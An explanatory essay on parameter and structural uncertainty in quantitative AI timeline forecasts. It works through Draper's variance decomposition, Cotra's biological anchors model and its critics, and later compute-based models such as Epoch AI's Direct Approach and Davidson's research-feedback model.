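# Structural and parameter uncertainty in quantitative AI timeline models

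## What are parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty?

A quantitative AI timeline model is a set of equations for forecasting when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone varies between models. Many forecasters want to know when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts several milestones, including the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The output is usually a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2060.

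*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes two families of quantitative AI timeline models. Compute-centric models project how much computation developers will be able to use to train an AI, and estimate the year in which that amount will match a reference amount, called an anchor. In the biological anchors model, the best known of this family, the anchor is an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Trend-extrapolation models extend an existing series of measurements, such as test scores, into the future.

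The inputs are the numbers that the equations need. *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of a compute-centric model by the research group Epoch AI, gives a typical set: an empirical law relating computation to performance, an estimate of the resources an AI would need before people could not tell its output from a human's, and projections for algorithms, investment and hardware. Nobody knows any of these exactly, so modellers give each input a range, and the width of the final distribution comes from these ranges.

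### From ranges to dates

A very small model is enough to show how. Suppose some capability of AI systems doubles every *d* months, and the milestone arrives when the capability reaches a threshold *H* times today's level. The number of doublings still to go is log₂ *H*, so the wait is

T = d × log₂ H

If *d* is 6 months and *H* is 1,024, ten doublings remain and the wait is 60 months.

If the forecaster is unsure of both inputs, she can give each one a range. Her median for *d* is 6 months, with an 80% chance that it lies between 4 and 9. Her median for the number of doublings is 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 8 and 12.5, which puts the threshold between 256 and nearly 5,800 times today's level. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates T, and repeats this ten thousand times. The results form a distribution for T.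 With lognormal ranges (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) and independent draws, the median wait is 5 years, and 80% of the runs fall between 3.1 and 7.9 years. Most of that spread comes from *d*. The threshold has a much wider range but adds less spread, because it affects T only through its logarithm.

Real models are more complex, though some are close to this one. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project estimated how fast "coding uplift" is doubling and extrapolated until it reached the level of an Automated Coder. Coding uplift is the speedup that AI gives software engineers at AI companies, minus one, so that no speedup counts as zero.

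UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* quotes the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, who describe the aim of the exercise as studying the distribution of outputs "induced by probability distributions on inputs". Only the inputs vary between runs, and every run uses the same equations.

### Two kinds of doubt

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of a model's inputs, taking its equations as given. In the small model, the uncertain inputs are *d* and *H*, and the simulation accounts for the uncertainty in both.

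Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's equations, including which quantities matter, how they are connected and what shape the curves have. The small model is uncertain in at least two of these ways. First, the doubling time may not be constant. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), for example, propose a different curve for the data behind a well-known exponential trend in AI's time horizon. The time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI solves with a given probability, usually 50%. Second, the capability on the vertical axis may be the wrong one to watch. AI Futures Project has used time horizons for its forecasts and now has two other candidates, coding uplift and company revenue. Running the model ten million times instead of ten thousand would not settle either question, because every run uses the same curve shape and the same measure of capability.

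The newspaper article *Scientists need the guts to say I don't know* gives an everyday example. Someone opened a box of six eggs and found that all six had double yolks. An egg-industry spokesman said on the radio that one egg in 1,000 has a double yolk. He multiplied the six chances together and concluded that such a box should turn up once in 500 million years. The one-in-1,000 figure is doubtful because double yolks are far more common in some flocks than in others, and this is parameter uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is about whether the chances should be multiplied together at all. Eggs in a box tend to come from the same flock, so one double yolk makes the next more likely, and multiplying is then the wrong calculation. Using a much higher frequency could give the right answer for the whole box, but the model would then be badly wrong about single eggs.

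Statisticians described this distinction well before anyone built AI timeline models. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a model as a pair M = (S, θ). S is the set of structural assumptions, such as the functional form of a relationship (whether it is linear or exponential, for example), and θ is the set of parameters, whose meaning depends on S. Draper criticises the usual practice of searching the data for the single best structure, S\*, and then proceeding as though S\* had been known to be correct all along. Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, makes the same criticism of how statisticians estimate parameters, and adds that uncertainty about the model is likely to be more serious than the kinds of uncertainty that get more attention.

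Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), come at it from large scientific simulations, and their term is model inadequacy. It is the gap between the average behaviour of the real process and the model's output when every input has its true value. Paulo, in *Calibration and Validation of Computer Models*, gives the idea as a formula:

reality = model at the true inputs + bias

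Better knowledge of the inputs does not change the bias term. Kennedy and O'Hagan also point out that if the model is inadequate, it is unclear what the "true" value of an input is. If AI progress is in fact speeding up, for example, there is no true constant doubling time for the forecaster to be uncertain about. She can only find the value that best fits her data, and that value will change with the period the data cover.

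Chance is another source of spread. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000) counts it separately because even a correct model with correct inputs may describe a random process. The small model has no random element, so any given values of *d* and *H* produce only one date.

### How the two add up

Suppose a forecaster assigns weights to several models and averages their distributions using those weights. How wide is the resulting mixture?

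Call the weight of model *i* πᵢ, its mean date μᵢ and its standard deviation σᵢ. The mean of the mixture, μ, is the weighted average of the μᵢ. Take a date *y* drawn from model *i*. Its distance from the overall mean has two pieces:

y − μ = (y − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

Square this and average over all the dates that model *i* produces. The first piece gives σᵢ². The second is a constant and gives (μᵢ − μ)². The cross term vanishes, because y − μᵢ averages to zero within the model. Weighting across the models then gives the formula in Draper's paper:

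total variance = Σ πᵢσᵢ² + Σ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the average variance within the models, and the right-hand sum is the variance between their means.

If two equally weighted models are centred on 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, their mixture has a mean of 2035. The variance within each model is 4, and the variance between the models is 25 because each model's mean lies 5 years from 2035. The total variance is 29, which gives a standard deviation of 5.4 years. A forecaster who picked either model and simulated it perfectly would report a standard deviation of 2 years, leaving out 25/29, or 86%, of the variance.

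The standard deviation does not describe the shape of this mixture. If both distributions are bell curves, the mixture has two humps, and its mean, 2035, is one of the less likely years between them. Its 80% interval runs from about 2028 to 2042, more than 13 years, while each model's 80% interval spans about 5 years.

The effect of this disagreement depends heavily on how wide each model's distribution is. If both models had a standard deviation of 10 years instead of 2, with the same 10-year gap between them, the combined standard deviation would be 11.2 years. The disagreement would then add only 12% to the spread, whereas it nearly tripled the spread in the first case.

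Draper proposes the formula as the basis for what he calls a model uncertainty audit, and carries one out on oil prices. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios for their inputs. Draper used the results to build a distribution for the price of oil in 1986. About 40% of its variance came from uncertainty about the inputs, and another 40% came from disagreement between the models when given the same inputs. The remaining 20% was ordinary forecasting error, whose size Draper had to assume because the group had not estimated it. Running all twelve scenarios through only one of the models would not have revealed the disagreement between models.

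### Where the line blurs

So far parameters and structure look like separate things. Often they are a matter of how somebody wrote the equation down.

The small model assumes exponential growth. A more general equation for a capability *C* is

dC/dt = k × Cᵖ

Growth is linear at p = 0 and exponential at p = 1. Above 1 it is superexponential, with doublings that get faster, and between 0 and 1 the doublings get slower. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before it. If the first doubling takes 6 months, ten doublings take 60 months at p = 1, as before, but 39 months at p = 1.15 and 100 months at p = 0.85. (At p = 1.15 the curve goes to infinity after 61 months, about when the plain exponential reaches the threshold.) A modest change in this one exponent, which the simulation of *d* and *H* implicitly held fixed, therefore moves the date about as far as the simulation's 80% interval,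 which ran from 38 to 95 months.

But once the forecaster has written the equation this way, *p* is an input. She can give it a range and draw values from that range, as with any other input. The structural question of whether growth is exponential has become a question about the value of a parameter.

Draper calls this continuous model expansion. His example uses Charles Darwin's measurements of the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher analysed them, assuming that the errors followed the Gaussian bell curve. In 1962 George Box and George Tiao replaced the bell curve with a family of curves indexed by a number α. The curve is flat at α = −1, double exponential (with a sharp peak and heavy tails) at 1, and Gaussian at 0, so Fisher's analysis amounts to being certain that α is 0.

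A timeline model whose inputs include an exponent like *p* may already account for structural uncertainty, so a critic has to check the equations before claiming that the model ignores it. Draper notes, however, that some alternative structures have no smooth index connecting them, so the modeller has to list them one by one and weight them.

Some uncertainty remains however much of this the modeller does. One source is causes that the equation omits. No values of *k* and *p* will produce five years of normal growth followed by a halt because electricity ran short or governments banned large training runs. The modeller can add a term for electricity, but only if she thinks of including it.

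A model may also forecast the wrong target. The capability could cross the threshold on the predicted day without the milestone arriving, because the measure was a poor stand-in for what people cared about. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to both families of models. They write that in models based on the brain, the step from matching the brain's computation to general intelligence "is assumed rather than demonstrated". For trend models, they find it unclear how measurable scores relate to general intelligence.

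There are also possibilities that nobody has modelled, and we can say little about them except that there are a great many. Draper illustrates how many with ten yes-or-no observations in a row. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and a model assigns a probability to each, so the space of all models has 1,023 dimensions. The usual assumption, that the observations are independent and each has the same chance of a yes, restricts the model to a single curve in that space. Every further observation roughly doubles the number of dimensions, while evidence about which model is right accumulates far more slowly. A forecaster therefore has to give zero probability to almost every possible structure before starting. Under Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, a structure that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever evidence arrives.

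### The criticism

A forecaster who uses only one set of equations sets the between-model term in the variance formula to zero without estimating it. Critics argue that this term is large for AI timelines, so the published distributions are too narrow, even if they look wide. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) makes a version of this argument against the forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Part of the dispute was over which curve to fit. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and disputed others.

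Wide input ranges don't account for the possibility that a model has the wrong structure, even when they span several powers of ten, as some do in compute-centric models. Suppose a model assumes a constant doubling time, *d*, and *d* ranges from 2 to 20 months. The capability still reaches the threshold in every run. If the true curve is an S-curve that levels off below the threshold, the right answer is "never", but no range for *d* gives that answer any probability.

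The modeller also cannot rely on data to expose a bad structure in time. *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure*, a review of environmental modelling, distinguishes models used for interpolation, where field data exist for the quantity of interest, from models used to extrapolate beyond the data. Timeline models are an extreme case of extrapolation, since nobody has observed the arrival of transformative AI. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method corrects a model by comparing its predictions with observations, but the relevant observations for timeline models do not exist yet. Draper remarks that structural uncertainty is greatest when data are scarce.

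Modellers who use their data to choose a curve may become overconfident in it. Draper reports a 1991 simulation study in which Adams tried 114 strategies for building a regression model on artificial data whose predictors had no relation to the outcome. A sound procedure should have produced an average p-value of 0.5, where the p-value is the chance of a fit at least that good arising by luck. Every strategy that used the data to select variables by one of two standard methods averaged below 0.01. On this argument, a forecaster who tries a few curves on a dozen data points, keeps the one that looks best and then reports the uncertainty of its parameters is making a milder version of the same mistake.

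Agreement between models would not reassure the critic much either. Sarma and colleagues describe a young field with few independent models and modellers. Modellers who share an assumption will all leave doubt about it out of their distributions.

The criticism is about coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model and its assumptions. Readers tend to overlook that condition. If the critics are right, an 80% interval that leaves out uncertainty about those assumptions will contain the true value noticeably less than 80% of the time, and readers can't tell from the simulation's output how much less.

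## How did the biological anchors model produce its distribution, and what did it get wrong?

Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know whether transformative AI might arrive soon enough to affect its spending. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) splits the forecast into two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and when some developer could afford that much. Cotra gave the required computation an extremely wide distribution, but she used single best guesses for the growth in affordable computation, where she made her largest known error.

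Cotra told the podcast host Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that transformative AI would make the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model forecasts when the computation to train one such AI will become affordable, which she used as a proxy for when this change would happen.

### Six estimates of the computation needed

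Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³. Because no transformative AI existed to measure, Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and estimated how much computation had gone into making it. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the brain's training.

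The "lifetime anchor" estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI system from one person's upbringing. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and an infant takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which makes 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra centred the anchor about a thousand times higher because AI systems need far more examples than people do. Another anchor uses the whole of evolution instead. Neurons appeared roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago, and Cotra guessed that all the animals alive at any moment perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second between them, treating the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

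Most of the weight went to three "neural network anchors", which assume an AI of roughly brain size that developers train much as they train neural networks now. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the AI performs to process what a person would in one second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the network, which is about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × Pᵅ is the number of training samples the network needs, with K around 1,700 and α around 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse.

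Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A network learning to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second. Learning to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do might need feedback over months or years, because natural selection tuned that ability over whole generations. She therefore considered values from one second to 32 years and split the range into three. In the middle range, H is typically 32,000 seconds (about nine hours). The number of samples is then 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴, and the total is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her simulation drew all of these quantities from distributions and had a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

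The remaining anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but takes the number of parameters from the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
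| Genome | Genome-sized parameter count, feedback over years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than every anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

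(An explanation of the model by Epoch AI gives the short- and long-horizon weights as 15% and 20%, the reverse of Cotra's.)

Each anchor also has its own wide distribution. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra multiplied the central estimate by a skewed distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. She then reasoned that some company would already have trained a transformative AI if 10²³ FLOP were enough, so she set the probability below that level to about zero and reduced the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP by progressively smaller amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The final mixture gives meaningful probability to anything between 10²⁴ and 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

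### From a requirement to a date

What a developer can afford in a given year is the money it will spend on one training run times the FLOP that a dollar buys. Better algorithms help as well, by lowering the requirement. Cotra projected all three:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years after that, and cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
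- Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. It also has a ceiling, between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold improvement over the century. For the medium-horizon anchor the ceiling is a thousandfold.

The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the model's distribution over required compute that falls below the amount affordable that year. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's best guess was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052.

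Each rate in the list is a single number. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of the projections, but these are separate runs with other settings, and the best-guess distribution gives them no weight. This was Matthew Barnett's main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). The distribution, which runs from 2031 to beyond 2100, leaves out Cotra's uncertainty about hardware prices, although readers will assume it is included.

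Barnett also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic, since prices had recently been halving only every three to four years. He expected the corrected distribution to be wider and later. One commenter pointed out that widening a distribution adds probability to very early dates as well as very late ones, so Barnett's first point should have raised his probability for the 2020s.

An exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives some idea of how much these best guesses matter. It replaced Cotra's projections with forecasts that superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had made in a 2022 tournament, and left the requirement distribution unchanged. The superforecasters expected prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4. Their median answers lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from about 46% to 20%,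 and moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive answers gave a 32% chance by 2050, and their most conservative gave 7%.

So the parameter uncertainty that Cotra had left out made a difference of decades. But a range only helps if it is close to the true value. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost $50 million to train in 2022.

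### What the weights cover

Cotra's model includes some structural uncertainty, so the criticism that timeline models leave it out is only partly true of hers. The anchors are rival accounts of where the compute requirement comes from, and she weighted them instead of choosing one. The model also has a distribution for the exponent α, which allows for some doubt about how quickly data needs grow with network size.

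Draper's variance formula shows how much disagreement between the anchors adds to the variance. The calculation here treats the medians in the table as means, works in orders of magnitude, and leaves out the "none of these" row. The weighted average is 3.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the disagreement between anchors alone has a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude. Using only the medium-horizon anchor would give almost the same centre but remove all of that spread.

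The 10% reserve covers the possibility that the whole family of anchors is too low. Cotra could not estimate how much more computation would be necessary in that case, so she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. She considered a reserve of 25% defensible too, but not 50%. The reserve only makes the forecast date later, and the model has no matching reserve for the possibility that every anchor is too high, or that developers reach transformative AI by a route that hardly depends on this sort of training run. Cotra mentioned one such route to Filan, saying that a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before any single model could.

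How to combine the anchors was also a structural choice. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. Averaging the anchors' distributions treats them as competing hypotheses, one of which is right. If the anchors were independent measurements of a single quantity, Bayesian reasoning would call for multiplying their distributions. For two anchors centred on 10³¹ and 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, averaging gives a standard deviation of 4.6 orders of magnitude and multiplying gives 2.1. Averaging seems the better choice here because the anchors make incompatible assumptions about what training requires, but it is still an assumption that none of the model's input ranges reflect.

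In every run, whatever the anchor, the model also assumes that computation is the bottleneck, that data and training environments are available when needed, and that algorithms improve smoothly up to a ceiling. It leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a feedback that Tom Davidson added to the model in 2023.

Cotra told Filan that she thought the uncertainty outside the model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside it, because the compute requirement already spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. This comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because converting orders of magnitude of FLOP into years requires dividing by a growth rate, which was one of the inputs she had fixed.

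### Yudkowsky's objection and the idea of a bound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the model's structure in a 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected some change of paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. No smooth rate of "algorithmic progress" describes a change like that, so putting a range on the rate would not have answered the objection.

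Yudkowsky also argued that transformative AI would arrive earlier than Cotra estimated. If deep learning would not produce it until the 2050s, people had three decades and a strong incentive to find a better method. He concluded that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or another method would succeed first.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism was aimed at claims Cotra had not made. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but still found the method useful. He argued that training one gigantic network is a brute-force way of getting transformative AI. If it will be affordable by some date, that date is a soft upper limit, because researchers may well find a cheaper way before then. On this reading, Yudkowsky's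 argument is hardly an objection, because an upper limit already allows for a better paradigm producing transformative AI sooner.

The defence is a good one, but it turns the output from a distribution over arrival dates into a limit on them. 78% by 2100 then means "at least 78%", and 2052 is a late estimate, though readers took it for a central one. Cotra herself did not use the model purely as a limit. She adopted a median of about 2050 as her own forecast because she thought the model was probably too optimistic about the near term, when unforeseen bottlenecks would matter, and too pessimistic about the long term, when other routes would open up.

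The bound also depends on the least-researched parts of the model. Karnofsky had stressed that computation would probably be plentiful by 2100, even on conservative estimates of the amount needed. Barnett replied that this followed mainly from the assumption that prices would keep halving every 2.5 years. Under Cotra's own conservative settings, developers do not get very close to the evolution anchor this century. Brute force also has to work in principle, and Cotra lists ways it might not, such as training methods that get stuck in poor solutions however large the network is.

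The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist went further in criticizing the model's dependence on hardware, calling the whole model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He added that Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component and had relied mostly on one paper about image classifiers.

### The 2026 retrospective, checked

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, a change she attributed more to further thought and discussion than to events in the world. When Alexander looked back in February 2026, most of the dates under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. His account relies on figures that John Crox compiled, largely from Epoch AI, to grade Davidson's version of the model.

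On those figures, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which added somewhat to physical compute. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year, compared with 200% in Crox's figures. Effective compute combines all of these by adjusting training computation for better algorithms. They expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

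A simple case shows what an error like this does to a date. Suppose the requirement is ten orders of magnitude above today's largest training run, and physical compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. If algorithms improve by a fraction *g* each year, the wait is

years = 10 / (0.5 + log₁₀(1 + g))

A rate of 30% a year gives 16.3 years, and 200% gives 10.2. The error makes a bigger difference when physical compute grows more slowly. Cotra's long-run assumptions about prices and spending imply that it grows by only 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, and at that pace the two rates give 26 years and 13.

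The next table applies the same arithmetic to the anchors, using Alexander's totals. It starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if growth stayed constant and algorithmic progress had no limit.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
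| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Faster growth makes every date earlier and reduces the gaps between them. The anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, which spreads their dates over 23 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years. Changing the horizon from long to short, which reduces the computation required by a factor of ten million, moves the date by 13 years at the slower rate. Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the computation required, and it was the only input she gave probability distributions.

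Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold growth a year does not follow from Cotra's long-run assumptions. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two, and the compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5, the combined growth is 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year. Cotra expected faster growth before 2025, while spending caught up, and the 3.6 seems to describe those years. This difference in growth rates is also why her median was 2052, while the table puts the medium-horizon anchor in 2041. Alexander puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra puts it at 10⁴¹. Growth in hardware price-performance was close to Cotra's forecast, but the level was not. She had forecast 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025, and by 2022 she had raised that almost tenfold.

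More seriously, the date Alexander uses to show that Cotra's model was basically sound came from a different model. Crox got 2030, which matched current opinion, by correcting the growth rates in Davidson's model. That model includes AI speeding up AI research and had a median of 2043 before any correction, so the result does not show what Cotra's equations would give with corrected growth rates.

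Alexander also says that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, since AI systems already manage tasks that take people hours. He seems to confuse the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks, with Cotra's effective horizon length, which measures how long training has to wait for feedback. If systems that learned largely by predicting the next word can do hours of work, that is some evidence for short horizons, because it suggests that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to longer tasks, a possibility Cotra lists.

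As the weighted average above shows, he is right that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only the medium-horizon one would barely move the centre of the distribution. But it would change the tails a great deal.

### What kind of mistake was it?

The model's simplest error was setting the rate of algorithmic progress too low. Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI because nobody could optimise for it directly, so she lowered the rate to around 30%. On a logarithmic scale, that adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the rest comes from the 68% estimate she started with.

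It is less clear whether 200% was the "true value" all along. Alexander attributes the low figure to differences between tasks, which can change measured progress by a factor of ten. He says progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and fast at the frontier. If so, the equation was wrong too, because it assumes one steady rate of algorithmic progress for every task. But this can't fully explain the low figure, because Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also studied image classification in 2022 and estimated a halving every nine months, or about 150% a year.

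The ceiling on algorithmic progress was part of the model's functional form, and it would have reduced the effect of any correction to the rate. In the simple case with a gap of ten orders of magnitude, suppose algorithms can improve at most a thousandfold, the limit Cotra set for the medium-horizon anchor. At 30% a year, the ceiling makes no difference. At 200% a year, algorithms reach it after 6.3 years and hardware alone must close the rest of the gap, so the wait is 14 years instead of 10.2. Correcting the rate from 30% to 200% therefore shortens the wait by a little over two years with the ceiling, compared with six years without it. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since the middle of 2020, they will reach the thousandfold ceiling by the end of 2026.

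Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote in 2022 that the model was overconfident because variables like algorithmic efficiency were fixed at single values. This still seems the most useful diagnosis. Alexander suggests that giving these variables distributions would have led to a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. With a range of 20% to 200% a year, at least some of the model's runs would have used the pace that Crox later found. The model left out this ordinary parameter uncertainty even though it covered structural uncertainty unusually thoroughly.

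None of this yet shows that Cotra's interval failed, because her central 80% runs from 2031 to past 2100. So far, observers can check only growth rates. When Alexander says the 2050s are no longer plausible, he is comparing her median with current opinion, which is better informed than hers was but is still a forecast.

### Replies to Alexander

One critic disputed that progress had stayed within the paradigm. Since about 2024, developers have gained a lot by letting models compute for longer when they answer, and the critic argued that this was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The biological anchors model has no term for it because it counts only training computation. Alexander had considered the same development and judged it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter who partly agreed with him added that the longer computation soon costs more than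 hiring people, which limits how much of it developers can use.

The same critic thought that averaging the anchors concealed a deeper problem. Rough estimates work when each factor is off by a modest amount. If five factors are each off by a factor of about two, in random directions, their product is off by a factor of four or five. If one factor has no connection to the real quantity, averaging can't repair the result. The critic saw the evolution anchor, most of which is computation by nematodes, as a sign that the method no longer had much to do with its subject. This is a little unfair, because Cotra gave that anchor only 10% of the weight and meant it as close to a worst case. But the critic is right that weighting the anchors only spreads belief over the candidates on the list, and can't correct for a poor way of generating that list.

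Others doubted that a single parameter had decided the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, replaced only the distribution for required computation with one he found reasonable, and reported a median of about 2030. Crox reached the same year by changing growth rates. Because these two unrelated corrections gave the same answer, that answer can't show which input was wrong. One critic asked why anyone should trust the model if it produces 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's inputs. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he agreed that people do fit models to what they already believe.

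A commenter on the retrospective took that worry further, suggesting that social pressure might have settled on a forecast in the 2050s in advance, so that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other input to compensate. Alexander disagreed, saying that Cotra had little freedom over that rate because Hernandez and Brown's paper was practically the only study of its kind in 2020. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which lists about five changes that bring the date forward, none of which is simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The revision shows that she could have reached a much earlier median in 2020 without changing the parameter that Alexander blames, though it doesn't show that pressure influenced her.

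## How far apart are compute-based models with different structures?

Later compute-based models still compare the compute that transformative AI needs with the compute a developer can afford, as Cotra's did, but they change the equations for one or the other. The published medians, including hers, range from 2029 to 2052, though some of that gap comes from newer data and from forecasting different milestones.

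### A requirement taken from scaling laws

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, first released in May 2023, replaces the brain with a scaling law, an equation fitted to experiments on how a language model's errors shrink as developers enlarge it and give it more data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D were, because human text is partly unpredictable. The gap L − E measures how far the model's text differs from human text. The smaller the gap, the more text a judge has to read to tell the two apart. Epoch AI set the required amount of text at roughly the length of a scientific manuscript, reasoning that an AI whose papers pass for a scientist's can probably do transformative work.

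The computation required rises very steeply with that length. The number of tokens an ideal judge needs is inversely proportional to L − E. If developers divide computation optimally between size and data, L − E falls in proportion to computation raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is 0.154 at the central values of 0.34 and 0.28. Turning this round gives

computation ∝ (tokens needed)^6.5

In Epoch AI's model, doubling the length of text that must pass as human multiplies the computation required by about 90. Epoch polled its own staff to get an 80% range for that length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the required computation over 13 orders of magnitude. A second polled number, for how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge, adds several more orders of magnitude.

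The simulation samples both of these numbers, the coefficients of the scaling law, the growth rates of spending and algorithms, and the limits on each. The form of the scaling law is the same in every run, and so is a correction that Epoch AI added because it regards the result as an upper limit, as Karnofsky did with biological anchors. The correction multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

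### AI that speeds up research

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He kept a brain-based compute requirement, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP, but modeled progress toward it differently. Chips and algorithms improve on a schedule in Cotra's model, whereas in Davidson's they improve through research, and AI does a growing share of that research. Larger training runs produce AI that can automate more tasks, which increases research and investment and makes the next runs larger still.

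A common equation for this kind of research is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is software efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent φ describes how much harder improvements become to find as S rises, and λ describes the diminishing returns to adding researchers at the same time. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R would rise in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S would be proportional to S^(λ − φ). Progress would then accelerate if λ were larger than φ and slow down if it were smaller.

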